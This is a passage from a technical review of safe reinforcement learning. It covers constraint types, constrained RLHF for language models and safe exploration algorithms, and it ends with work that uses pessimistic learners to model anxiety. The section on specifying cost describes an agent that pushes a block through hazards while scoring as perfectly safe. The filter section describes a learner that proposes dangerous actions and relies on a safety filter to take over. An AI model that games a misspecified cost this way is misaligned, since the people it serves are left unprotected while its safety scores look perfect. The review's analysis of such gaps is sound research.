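*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) identifies seven common constraints. These include limits on the expected total cost, the expected time in unsafe states, the probability of ever entering one, the total cost of every run, and the cost at every step. Other researchers limit the CVaR of cost, the average over the highest-cost runs, which is not among the seven. For example, *TRC* (2023) constrains CVaR using a trust-region method like CPO.

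The choice of limit changes what the agent in the two-policy example may do. Suppose every run of A costs 30, every run of B costs 10, and the agent picks one at random before each run.

| Limit | Largest share of A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 20 | 50% | 8 |
| At most 10% of runs cost more than 20 | 10% | 6.4 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 20 | 5% | 6.2 |
| No run costs more than 20 | 0% | 6 |

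Like Heger's α-value, the probability limit does not depend on the size of the failures. If A cost 3,000 per run, the agent could still use it 10 per cent of the time under the probability limit, but only about 0.03 per cent of the time under the CVaR limit.

A designer can limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, because the probability is never higher than that number. This may be far too strict. If each run that enters an unsafe area stays there for 50 steps, limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per run allows only one run in 5,000 to fail, even though the designer was willing to accept one in a hundred. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain derive a way to train on the probability directly and show that it can offer a better trade-off between reward and safety.

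A limit on the cost at each step restricts when costs occur as well as their total. A robot arm that slightly exceeds its safe torque on twenty steps may have the same total cost as one that greatly exceeds it once, but the single large overload may break the motor. A per-step limit can rule out that overload, but some versions limit only the expected cost at each step, which still allows rare large overloads.

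Stricter cost limits are harder to learn to meet. Sauté, the method behind PPOSauté in the CRAX results, is designed to keep every run within the cost limit. Wachi and colleagues list it as having a safety guarantee after convergence, but PPOSauté was safe on only a quarter of the CRAX tasks, even when judged by average cost, which is a weaker standard.

### Constrained training of language models

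Developers of language models face a similar conflict, because refusing a request is usually safe but unhelpful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. Annotators agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

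The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Ideally, every response would score zero or less. Dai and colleagues found this too difficult to enforce, so they used a multiplier to limit the average score instead. Safe responses can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses that score −1 and one that scores 9 have an average of zero.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the model more helpful. The researchers added new adversarial prompts in the later rounds, so the improvement was not due to the multiplier alone. They tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the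 other, and the moderate ones still did less well than the adjustable multiplier.

Later work has tried to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the average cost to stay within its limit with high probability, which allows for sampling error. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the constraint is broken. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its response.

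*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) aims to guard against rare, severe harms by comparing the trained model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The method can give more weight to high costs, and the risk measures it covers include CVaR. The resulting models were less harmful than those from Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

But their constraint is weaker than the aim, because it adds up the improvements over the reference model without subtracting the places where the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model's responses cost 0, 4 or 8 with equal probability, and the trained model's cost 0, 0 or 12. The middle third has improved by 4, which can satisfy the constraint even though the worst third has become more harmful.

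Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, creates a different problem. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows that this division can cancel the multiplier, λ. Suppose two responses to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) times that probability. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ is 0, and 0 and −2 when λ is 4. Both pairs become +1 and −1 after standardisation, so the larger penalty does not change the responses' final scores. In Han's experiments, adding a safety budget in this way did not reduce harm.

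*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the cancellation by standardising reward and cost separately before applying the multiplier. With a required level of correctness as the constraint, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 88.7 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly. An earlier GRPO method for several objectives reached 76.8 per cent, and PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1 per cent. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to models that control robots.

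### Specifying and measuring cost

The main objection to all these methods is that they limit only harm that someone has specified and can measure. In one CRAX task, an agent pushes a block to a goal through an area with hazards. The agent incurs a cost when it touches a hazard but not when the block does, so it can push the block through every hazard and still score as perfectly safe. If the block represented a patient on a trolley, the cost limit would not protect the patient.

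Specifying harm also requires judgments that people may disagree about. Under the annotation guidelines for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends Safe RLHF to models that process images, a bare refusal scores 0 for harmlessness, and only a well-reasoned response that helps to reduce harm can score 2 or 3. Another developer might reasonably consider the bare refusal completely harmless, and training with the same budget would then produce a different model.

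Even an agreed definition needs an accurate measure. The final cost model in Safe RLHF classified about 86 per cent of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Han shows that a systematic error in such a measure shifts the limit. If a scorer overstates the rate of some behaviour by b, a budget of d limits the true rate to d − b. One scorer overstated how often a model refused harmless requests by 16 percentage points, so a budget of 10 per cent set a real target of −6 per cent, which no model can meet. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and worked against the limit on harm, even though the model refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests.

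Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled responses per question. On new adversarial prompts, the rate of harmful responses was 8.9 per cent without a budget, 7.6 per cent with the uncorrected scorer, and 4.8 per cent with the corrected one. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3 to 4 per cent in a test of 100 prompts.

Even with a perfect scorer, the multiplier can move in the wrong direction when harms are rare. Suppose the budget is one harmful response per thousand and the true rate is two per thousand. A batch of 1,000 responses has about a 14 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the multiplier falls when it should rise. Comparing the budget with a 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the harm rate would prevent this, but that limit would fall to the budget only after about 3,000 consecutive responses without harm.

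## Keeping within cost limits during learning

An agent that meets its cost limit by the end of training may exceed it many times before then. In the two-policy example from the previous section, the agent alternates between policy A, which costs 30, and policy B, which costs 10, so it exceeds the limit of 20 by 10 in every second round.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of measuring such violations. Soft violation adds up excesses and shortfalls, which cancel out here. Hard violation adds up only the excesses and comes to about 5,000 after 1,000 rounds.

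Some algorithms limit hard violation without eliminating it. OptCMDP's bound on total violation grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes doubles the total violation allowed but halves the average per episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) aims for a similar guarantee when the limit applies to each step. It assumes that a safe policy exists but does not require the agent to know one.

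Avoiding every violation requires prior knowledge. Suppose a robot must go through one of two identical doors, one of which opens onto a stairwell. Whatever rule the robot uses to choose, its chance of falling is at least 50 per cent in one of the two possible layouts. The designer has to supply the knowledge, for example as a policy known to be safe, a set of safe starting states, or a model of the environment.

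### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, assume that the agent starts with a baseline policy whose average cost is known and below the budget. The baseline may earn little reward. To improve on it safely, the agent overestimates costs where data are scarce:

pessimistic cost = ĉ(s, a) + e(s, a) + H × p(s, a)

Here ĉ is the average observed cost, e is a margin for error in that average, and p is a margin for error in the transition probabilities. The number of steps in an episode, H, multiplies p because a wrong transition can affect every later step, and each step can cost up to 1. Both margins shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

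A cost penalty alone would discourage the agent from trying anything unfamiliar. DOPE therefore adds a reward bonus, also based on e and p. The bonus is larger when the baseline's cost is closer to the budget. Before each episode, the agent solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. It may also assume the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data. The term H × p is large enough to cover the resulting error in predicted cost, so with high probability every policy the agent runs stays within the budget.

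The two-policy example shows how the set of safe policies grows. Suppose the baseline, policy B, has a known cost of 10, and the agent knows only an upper limit on policy A's cost. The agent chooses between them at random before each run, using A as often as the pessimistic cost allows.

| Upper limit on A's cost | Largest share of A | True average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 12.2 | 6.4 |
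| 50 | 25% | 15 | 7 |
| 35 | 40% | 18 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 50% | 20 | 8 |

Each run of A provides data that lower the limit, so the agent can use A more often. The average cost stays within the budget throughout, and the reward rises to 8, the best achievable value.

In DOPE, even the baseline's pessimistic cost is over budget at first, so the agent runs only the baseline for an initial period. Its length is proportional to

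S²AH⁴/(d − d₀)²

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, d the budget and d₀ the baseline's cost. One of Bura and colleagues' test problems has three states, two actions, six steps, a budget of 3 and a baseline cost of 0.6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 4,000 episodes. For another, with 21 states and ten steps, it gives about 550,000.

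In the larger problem, an agent managing a video stream tries to keep the buffer from running empty while using a fast, expensive service on at most half of the steps on average. Over 20 runs, DOPE had no violations, while OptCMDP exceeded the limit significantly. OptCMDP lost less reward than DOPE because it did not have to explore safely. An earlier safe method also had no violations, but it stayed with the baseline for so long that it lost much more reward than DOPE.

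Yu, Lee and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, uses a tighter margin for transition errors. This reduces the bound on lost reward by a factor of √H, where H is the number of steps per episode, or about 5.5 for 30 steps. In a three-state problem with 30 steps, neither DOPE nor DOPE+ violated the cost limit in 200,000 episodes, and DOPE+ lost less reward. DOPE's proof requires that the penalty never rise, but it can rise when the agent first sees a rare transition. Yu, Lee and colleagues found this gap and show how to repair it.

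Zero violation here refers to the average cost of each policy or mixture of policies, not to the cost of a single run. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a similar mixture. While searching for a better policy, the agent chooses at random between the baseline and the new policy so that the average cost stays within the limits. If it chooses the new policy 25 per cent of the time, it runs the baseline an average of three times before each run of the new policy.

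The linear programme becomes impractical when there are many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to problems in which values are linear in known features, with computation that does not depend on the number of states. The agent returns to the safe policy only when it is too uncertain about that policy's cost. If the safe policy costs 10 and the budget is 20, the agent runs it until the margin of error is at most 5. The estimated cost is then at most 15, and adding the margin gives at most 20, so the safe policy passes the pessimistic test. However, the bound on lost reward grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task makes the bound 16 times as large.

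All these guarantees fail if the starting policy is not safe. Suppose the designer believes the baseline costs 10 when it costs 25. DOPE fixes the length of the initial period in advance, so the agent could keep following the baseline and exceed its budget of 20 for thousands of episodes. The pessimistic offline methods and robust planning described earlier can produce a safer baseline, but their guarantees depend on the dataset or the simulator.

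### Extending a set of safe states

A planetary rover needs a stricter limit than one on average cost, because a single bad step could destroy it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives each state a safety value that must never fall below a threshold. The method requires a known model of how actions move the agent, a few safe starting states, and L, the maximum rate at which the safety value can change with distance.

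Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2 per metre, and measurements show that the rover's current position has a safety value of at least 5. Every position within 2.5 metres must then be safe. If further measurements raise the lower limit to 7, the radius grows to 3.5 metres. The algorithm adds a position only if the rover can also reach it and return through safe positions, which excludes a flat ledge at the bottom of a slope too steep to climb.

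To extend the certified set, the rover measures safe positions next to uncertified ones, starting with the one whose safety value is most uncertain. Once the uncertainty is low enough, it stops exploring for safety and maximises reward within the set. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no violations. It also ran much faster, because the time to process each measurement does not grow as measurements accumulate.

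The guarantee covers every step with high probability, but it requires a signal that gives warning before a failure. Slope is suitable because the rover can measure it on safe ground, but a sensor that detects only whether the rover has overturned would give no warning. A wrong value of L is also dangerous. If the true rate is 4 per metre instead of 2, a position 2.5 metres away could have a safety value of −5.

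### Conservative safety critics

An agent whose only information about safety is whether a failure has occurred has to learn from failures. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) try to reduce the number of failures needed. They train a network, the safety critic, to overestimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. They use the loss from conservative Q-learning but reverse the sign of the pessimistic term, which raises the estimates for actions the current policy is likely to take and lowers them for actions in the data.

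The earlier formula for a table with a single state becomes

Q_C(a) = target + α(π(a)/b(a) − 1)

where π(a) is the policy's probability of choosing action a, b(a) is the action's share of the data, and α sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose the target is a 5 per cent chance of failure and α is 0.02. An action that the policy chooses 40 per cent of the time but that makes up only 10 per cent of the data gets an estimate of 11 per cent.

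Before acting, the agent draws an action from its policy and checks whether the critic's estimate is below a threshold. If not, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate, even though that action may be dangerous.

The threshold depends on recent failures:

threshold = (1 − γ)(allowed failure rate − recent failure rate)

With γ at 0.99, an allowed rate of 3 per cent and a recent rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate rises to 5 per cent, the threshold becomes negative. No probability can be below it, so the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimate until the failure rate falls.

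Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or better rewards. With stricter limits, the agents failed less often but learned more slowly. Even with an allowed failure rate of zero, they failed quite a few times early in training, because the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. Data from earlier failures could make the critic more accurate at the start, but the method offers little protection against a kind of failure that has never occurred.

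### Replacing a dangerous action

A filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a filter in their algorithm SOOPER, which starts with a safe policy obtained from a simulator or existing data. Each step works as follows:

1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. The filter estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy, adding a penalty where its model of the environment is uncertain.
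3. It discounts this estimate to the start of the episode and adds the cost incurred so far.
4. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes an action from the safe policy.

Suppose the budget is 20, the cost so far is 12, and the discount factor for the current step is 0.9. If the proposed action has an estimated future cost of 10, the total is 12 + 0.9 × 10 = 21, which is over budget, so the filter replaces the action. An action with an estimated future cost of 7 would bring the total to 18.3, so the agent could take it.

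The proof shows that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the budget in every episode. The safe policy must work from every state the agent might reach, not just the usual starting states. A policy trained to drive slowly, for example, may be unable to recover from a skid. The penalty in the proof can be very large. With γ at 0.99 and ten state variables, it includes a factor of about 400, so an agent that applied it in full would probably use the safe policy in almost every unfamiliar state.

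SOOPER substantially outperformed other safe exploration methods in both safety and reward on simulated robot tasks from two standard benchmarks. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on real hardware. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), one of their earlier algorithms, similarly combines optimism about unknown dynamics with pessimism about safety, and can learn from camera images. Wendl and colleagues note that ActSafe may perform poorly while exploring because it ignores reward during that stage.

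A filter has to intervene while a safe action is still available. If a robot moves at 4 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 3 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a collision. As *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out, stopping the experiment just before an unsafe state is not a solution, so the policy has to be safe indefinitely.

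### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield uses a formal model of which states can follow each action, and a rule such as "never enter a cliff square". Before training, a program marks the forbidden states. It then marks every state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no more to mark. During training, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

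In the basic cliff-walking task, a shield prevents every fall by blocking moves onto the cliff. This does not reduce the reward the agent can earn, because the shortest route, which takes 13 steps, is still available.

Suppose a gust can push the agent down one extra square after any move. On the squares beside the cliff, the shield allows only upward moves. The agent has to cross at least one row higher, which takes 15 steps even without gusts. If a gust can push it down two squares, every square above the cliff becomes unsafe, and the shield confines the agent to the first column. Like the worst-case criterion, this kind of shield ignores how unlikely the gusts are. If the designer leaves gusts out of the model, the shield allows the edge route and the agent can fall.

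Control barrier functions suit robots whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The designer defines a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter requires

h(s′) ≥ (1 − φ)h(s)

where φ is between 0 and 1. The safety margin can therefore shrink by at most a fraction φ at each step. The filter usually replaces an unacceptable action with the closest acceptable one.

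Suppose a robot that can stop instantly is 10 metres from a wall, h is its distance to the wall, and φ is 0.2. If the policy proposes moving 3 metres closer at every step, the filter reduces the first move to 2 metres and the second to 1.6 metres. The robot needs 11 steps to get within 1 metre of the wall, compared with three without the filter. With φ at 0.5, it needs four. For a robot that cannot stop instantly, h must be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

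The condition uses a model to predict the next state. If the wheels slip and the robot moves 20 per cent further than predicted, the filter with φ at 0.2 still keeps it from reaching the wall. But if the robot also drifts 0.1 metres towards the boundary at every step, whatever action it takes, it can end up about half a metre past the boundary. A designer who knows the largest possible drift can place the boundary further from the wall.

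### The escape policy of E4

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) introduces E4, an algorithm for agents that never restart from a safe state. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. Within the known states, the agent either follows a nearly optimal policy or heads for an unknown state. In unknown states, it takes whichever action it has tried least, as long as it can still escape within the cost limit.

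The escape policy returns the agent to the known states as quickly as possible. To estimate its cost, E4 assumes the worst transition model in an uncertainty set and the maximum cost at every step. Suppose costs are not discounted, the maximum cost per step is 1, the budget for unknown states is 10, and returning after one more exploratory action could cost up to 3 on average. The agent then starts its escape when its accumulated cost reaches 6. The current step and the return add at most 4 on average, which keeps the expected total within the budget. Once back in the known states, the agent follows a low-cost policy for a while before exploring again.

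Bossens and Bishop prove that E4 finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time and stays within its average cost limit with high probability throughout. They report no experiments, and the number of trials required can be enormous. For a grid with 100 states and five actions, their formula requires about 10³² visits before a state counts as known, assuming γ = 0.99, rewards and costs of at most 1, an allowed error of 1 and 95 per cent confidence.

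The escape policy also needs prior knowledge, because the agent has few or no observations of the unknown states. In Bossens and Bishop's grid example, an expert tells the agent how its moves work and that opposite walls are at least five steps apart. The choice of uncertainty set is critical, as in other robust methods. If the set is too broad, there may be no escape policy that fits the budget.

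E4 limits the average cost, so a single run can still exceed the budget. To make this rare, Bossens and Bishop suggest lowering the budget by three standard deviations. If costs are normally distributed, a run then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the original budget. Without that assumption, the chance is at most 10 per cent.

### Learners that depend on the filter

A filter can prevent an agent from learning what is dangerous. Suppose a robot earns reward for speed, and a filter brakes whenever the robot gets too close to a wall. If the training data pair the proposed action, full speed, with the result of braking, the robot learns that full speed near a wall is safe and may crash if someone removes the filter. Recording the braking action instead avoids this error, but the data then contain no examples of full speed near a wall, so the robot's estimate for that action may be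 wrong.

SOOPER trains its policy in a learned simulator that ends the run whenever the filter would intervene. The policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the safe policy would earn from that point. This encourages the policy to avoid interventions when it can earn more reward on its own.

The learned policy may still be unsafe without the filter. Suppose the safe policy's estimated return is 5, and the best action that would pass the filter leads to a return of 4. The learner does better by proposing a dangerous action and letting the safe policy take over, so the filter has to stay in place after training.

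## Pessimistic algorithms as models of anxiety

Engineers make algorithms pessimistic to protect robots from possible dangers. Psychologists have used the same algorithms to describe people whose unwarranted pessimism makes them miss rewards they could safely collect. In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) used beta-pessimistic Q-learning to explain three symptoms that many anxiety disorders share: overestimating threats, coming to fear places and events only remotely connected with them (fear generalisation), and avoiding threats long before they are near.

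### A false belief about later choices

These symptoms are puzzling because someone who can avoid a danger later has no need to avoid it now. In an example from Zorowitz and colleagues, cars endanger pedestrians, but a person who reliably obeys traffic signals gains little extra safety by staying indoors.

The maximum in the Q-learning update has the same effect. It assigns each state the value of its best action, so a reward raises the value of the states that lead to it, but a loss the agent can avoid does not lower the value of earlier states.

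People who expect to fail at avoiding the danger later do have a reason to avoid it now. Zorowitz and colleagues express this belief with Gaskett's rule, which they write as

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [r + γ(w max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′, a′))]

Their w is the weight on the best action, so the pessimism weight is β = 1 − w. All their settings appear below as values of β.

In the engineering experiments with this rule, an attacker took over some of the agent's actions. The anxiety model has no attacker, and its agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. However, the agent calculates those values as if it would sometimes choose the worst action later.

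The idea that anxious people feel a lack of control is much older than the model. Zorowitz and colleagues cite evidence that patients' symptoms ease as their sense of control over threats grows, though this correlation does not show which change causes the other.

### How threat spreads backwards

Suppose a corridor has three rooms, A, B and C, with a danger beyond C. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving from A to B, 1 for moving from B to C, and −10 for going on from C. It can leave from any room for a reward of 0, and there is no discounting.

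| β | Going on from C | Going on from B | Going on from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | −10 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | −10 | −4 | −1 |

With β at 0, room C is worth 0 because the agent will leave from there after collecting both rewards. With β at 0.2, room C is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so going on from B is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the agent leaves from B instead. With β at 0.5, the agent will not go on from A, two rooms before the only dangerous choice, and gives up a return of 2 that it could have collected without risk.

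Zorowitz and colleagues ran a similar calculation on an open grid with one square worth 10 and another worth −10. With β at 0, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those beside it. With β at 0.5, negative values spread to the surrounding squares. With β at 1, they spread further, and the agent took a longer detour around the danger. One change to the algorithm therefore reproduces all three symptoms in this grid.

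### Simulated experiments and real ones

All of the paper's own results are simulations. It compares them with earlier experiments on people, but does not fit the model to anyone's choices or report new data from patients.

One comparison uses a balloon task, in which people earn money for each pump of a virtual balloon and lose what they have collected if it pops. Earlier studies found that more anxious people stop sooner. In the simulation, each pump earned 1 point and the balloon tended to pop around the 16th pump, or the 8th in a riskier version. Agents with β at 0.4 stopped earlier than optimistic ones, and agents with β at 0.8 stopped even earlier. This is weak support for the model, because any agent that particularly dislikes losses would also stop early.

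In a 2019 experiment by Fung and colleagues, participants collected points while a virtual predator approached, and had to decide when to flee. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. The beta rule explains the difference, since pessimism about later choices matters only if there are later choices to make. A general dislike of being caught should have made anxious people flee earlier from both, although a fast attack may leave less room for differences in when people flee.

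The evidence on planning is less favourable. People often reject a sequence of choices that starts with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. The usual explanation, called pruning, is that they stop thinking about the sequence once they see the loss. In the pessimistic model, they consider the whole sequence but expect to choose badly after the loss, so they don't expect to recover it.

Suppose one branch starts with a loss of 70, followed by a choice between gaining 90 and losing 20. The other starts with a loss of 20, followed by a choice between gaining 20 and losing 20. An optimist values the branches at 20 and 0, so it chooses the first. With β at 0.5, the values are −35 and −20, so the agent chooses the second. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest varying only the outcomes that follow the large loss. Changing these outcomes should not affect the choices of people who prune, but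 pessimists should accept the large loss more often as the later outcomes improve.

Two earlier studies had linked this behaviour to mild symptoms, one to depression and the other to anxiety. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* tested 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy ones. Both groups avoided branches that began with large losses, but the study found no difference between the groups and no relationship with levels of depression or anxiety. If pessimism about later choices causes both this behaviour and anxiety, the more anxious participants should have avoided these branches more. But with 61 participants, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

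The model also applies only to disorders that involve worry about the future, such as generalised and social anxiety. Zorowitz and colleagues say it cannot account for the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder or the memory disturbances of post-traumatic stress.

### From anxiety to depression

Almost half of people who have been diagnosed with depression have also been diagnosed with an anxiety disorder, and some researchers think the anxiety often comes first. On this view, anxious people avoid so much that they miss rewards, come to believe rewards are unobtainable, and stop trying.

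Zorowitz and colleagues simulated this on another grid with β = 0.4. Over a few rounds of updates, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square until the agent expected no reward and stopped moving. An optimistic agent on the same grid learned to head for the reward.

The simulation leaves out an important factor, the rewards that an agent misses through avoidance. It updated the whole grid in every round, regardless of where the agent would have gone, so the simulated hopelessness came from the pessimistic values alone. Studies that follow patients over time would be needed to show whether they go through the same sequence.

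The model may also explain why anxiety can persist or return after treatment. If therapy lowers β from 0.5 to 0 in the corridor example but the old Q-values remain, going on from A still has a value of −1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value therefore keeps leaving and never learns that the value is wrong. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would have to go on from A twice, despite its estimate, before the value became positive. This fits the logic of exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear.

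### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

Pessimism about later choices cannot explain caution in a task with only one choice. Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012) studied such a task in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*. Sixteen people chose between coloured slot machines while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One machine always paid 20 cents, and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. The participants had to learn the payoffs by playing. Of the 234 trials in the scanner, 30 offered a choice between these two machines.

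The researchers compared three models. The first, ordinary temporal-difference learning, values both machines at 20 cents. The second allowed 40 cents to be worth more or less than twice as much as 20 cents. The third used Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, which has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. If the rate is 0.1 for good surprises and 0.3 for bad ones, the risky machine's value settles around 10 cents, so the agent prefers the certain 20.

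Mahajan and Seymour report that the third model fitted the choices best and that people who avoided the risky machine more had a higher learning rate for bad surprises. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in processing reward, closely matched the temporal-difference error. The values Niv and colleagues extracted from this activity also rose and fell with each person's willingness to take the risk.

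This is evidence that risk aversion can arise during learning, not only when people weigh up known odds. But sixteen people is a small sample for comparing individuals, and the experiment provides little evidence about fear because the worst outcome was winning nothing.

### Brave and timid mice

Other researchers have modelled caution with CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes. Mahajan and Seymour describe a study in which Gagne and Dayan reanalysed people's choices in the two-step task. In this task, the first choice usually leads to one of two further choices but sometimes to the other, and the second choice is only sometimes rewarded. Using a CVaR model, Gagne and Dayan found that many participants were highly risk-averse. This risk aversion had previously looked like a habit of repeating earlier choices.

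That result does not settle which form of CVaR people use. A companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), used simulations to show that nested CVaR can lead to very different behaviour from the other versions. It recommends navigation tasks to tell them apart, but leaves human experiments to later work.

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) applied nested CVaR to the behavior of 26 mice that found an unfamiliar object in a familiar arena, using data from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues. All the mice at first approached the object cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice switched to a confident approach, visited the object often, and later lost interest. Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept visiting at a steady rate.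 Nine timid mice remained cautious.

In the model, a mouse weighs its curiosity about the object against the chance that a predator will detect it. The mouse believes this chance grows the longer it stays. There was no predator, so every safe visit should have reduced its fear. The model represents caution through both the mouse's initial belief about the danger and the CVaR level α, which is lower for more risk-averse animals.

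In the best fits, timid mice had a lower α and a stronger, less flexible belief in danger. Such a mouse makes only short visits, so it never learns that long ones are safe, and its curiosity fades before its fear does. Like the agent that always leaves from room A, it avoids the experience that would correct its belief.

However, Shen and Dayan could not separate the two causes. A low α with a moderate belief in danger fitted a timid mouse's behaviour about as well as a higher α with a stronger belief. Differences in initial beliefs could reproduce the full range of behaviour even with α fixed at 1, which removes risk aversion, but differences in α alone could not. The study is therefore better evidence for differing beliefs about danger than for CVaR.

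Nine more mice met a familiar object in a new setting, and almost all were brave. Their fitted α was higher than that of brave mice that had met an unfamiliar object. This would be odd if α were a stable trait, but it may only reflect the difficulty of separating α from belief. Shen and Dayan suggest testing animals in a series of environments, because risk aversion should persist after an animal has learned the true danger, while the effect of a mistaken belief should fade.

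### Heavier weighting of punishment

Anxious people may have accurate expectations about their later choices and simply mind punishment more. *Learning Dynamics in Anxiety* (Muñiz Jiménez, Mijangos and Bouzas, 2025), a mathematical psychology conference paper, compared two models using simulated agents on the cliff-walking task. One model had separate learning rates for rewards and punishments, and the other had separate sensitivities, which set how much each outcome counts. Sensitivity to punishment mattered more than the speed of learning about it, and produced avoidance, overestimation of threat and generalisation.

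This shows that a second mechanism can produce the same symptoms, but the comparison did not include the beta rule. The agents also chose some actions at random, to represent imperfect control. Greater sensitivity to an avoidable punishment does not make an agent cautious in advance unless it also expects some chance of a mistake. For example, if the loss beyond room C rises from 10 to 100 and β stays at 0, going on from A and B is still worth 2 and 1, because the agent is certain to leave in time.

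In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) had participants choose between two options in each of 200 trials. One option paid out more often but sometimes also played an unpleasant sound that included a scream. The other never played the sound. The probabilities drifted during the task, so participants had to keep learning. The researchers tested 369 people and checked their findings in a second sample of 629.

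In both samples, people who reported more anxiety during the task chose the safe option more often and so earned less. The best model had separate learning rates and sensitivities for rewards and punishments. The balance between the two sensitivities accounted for part of the link between anxiety and avoidance, but the learning rate for punishments did not. More anxious people learned about the sound more slowly, the opposite of what a recent meta-analysis had found for symptoms of anxiety and depression. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, describe a study that may help explain such conflicts. In that study, worry was associated with faster learning from threat, and physical symptoms of anxiety with faster learning from safety.

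Yamamori and colleagues found a small effect, with a correlation of about 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2 per cent of the variation between people. Participants also set the volume of the sound themselves, and when the researchers adjusted for how unpleasant people had found it, the balance of sensitivities no longer explained the link. General symptoms of anxiety did not reliably predict avoidance either. Only 16 per cent of the first sample and 20 per cent of the second had clinically relevant symptoms, so the results may not apply to patients.

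The experiment supports punishment sensitivity as an explanation of avoidance in single choices, but it is not evidence against Zorowitz and colleagues' account. A choice in one trial did not affect what participants could do in the next, so believing that they would fail to avoid danger later gave them no reason to choose differently.

### Telling the explanations apart

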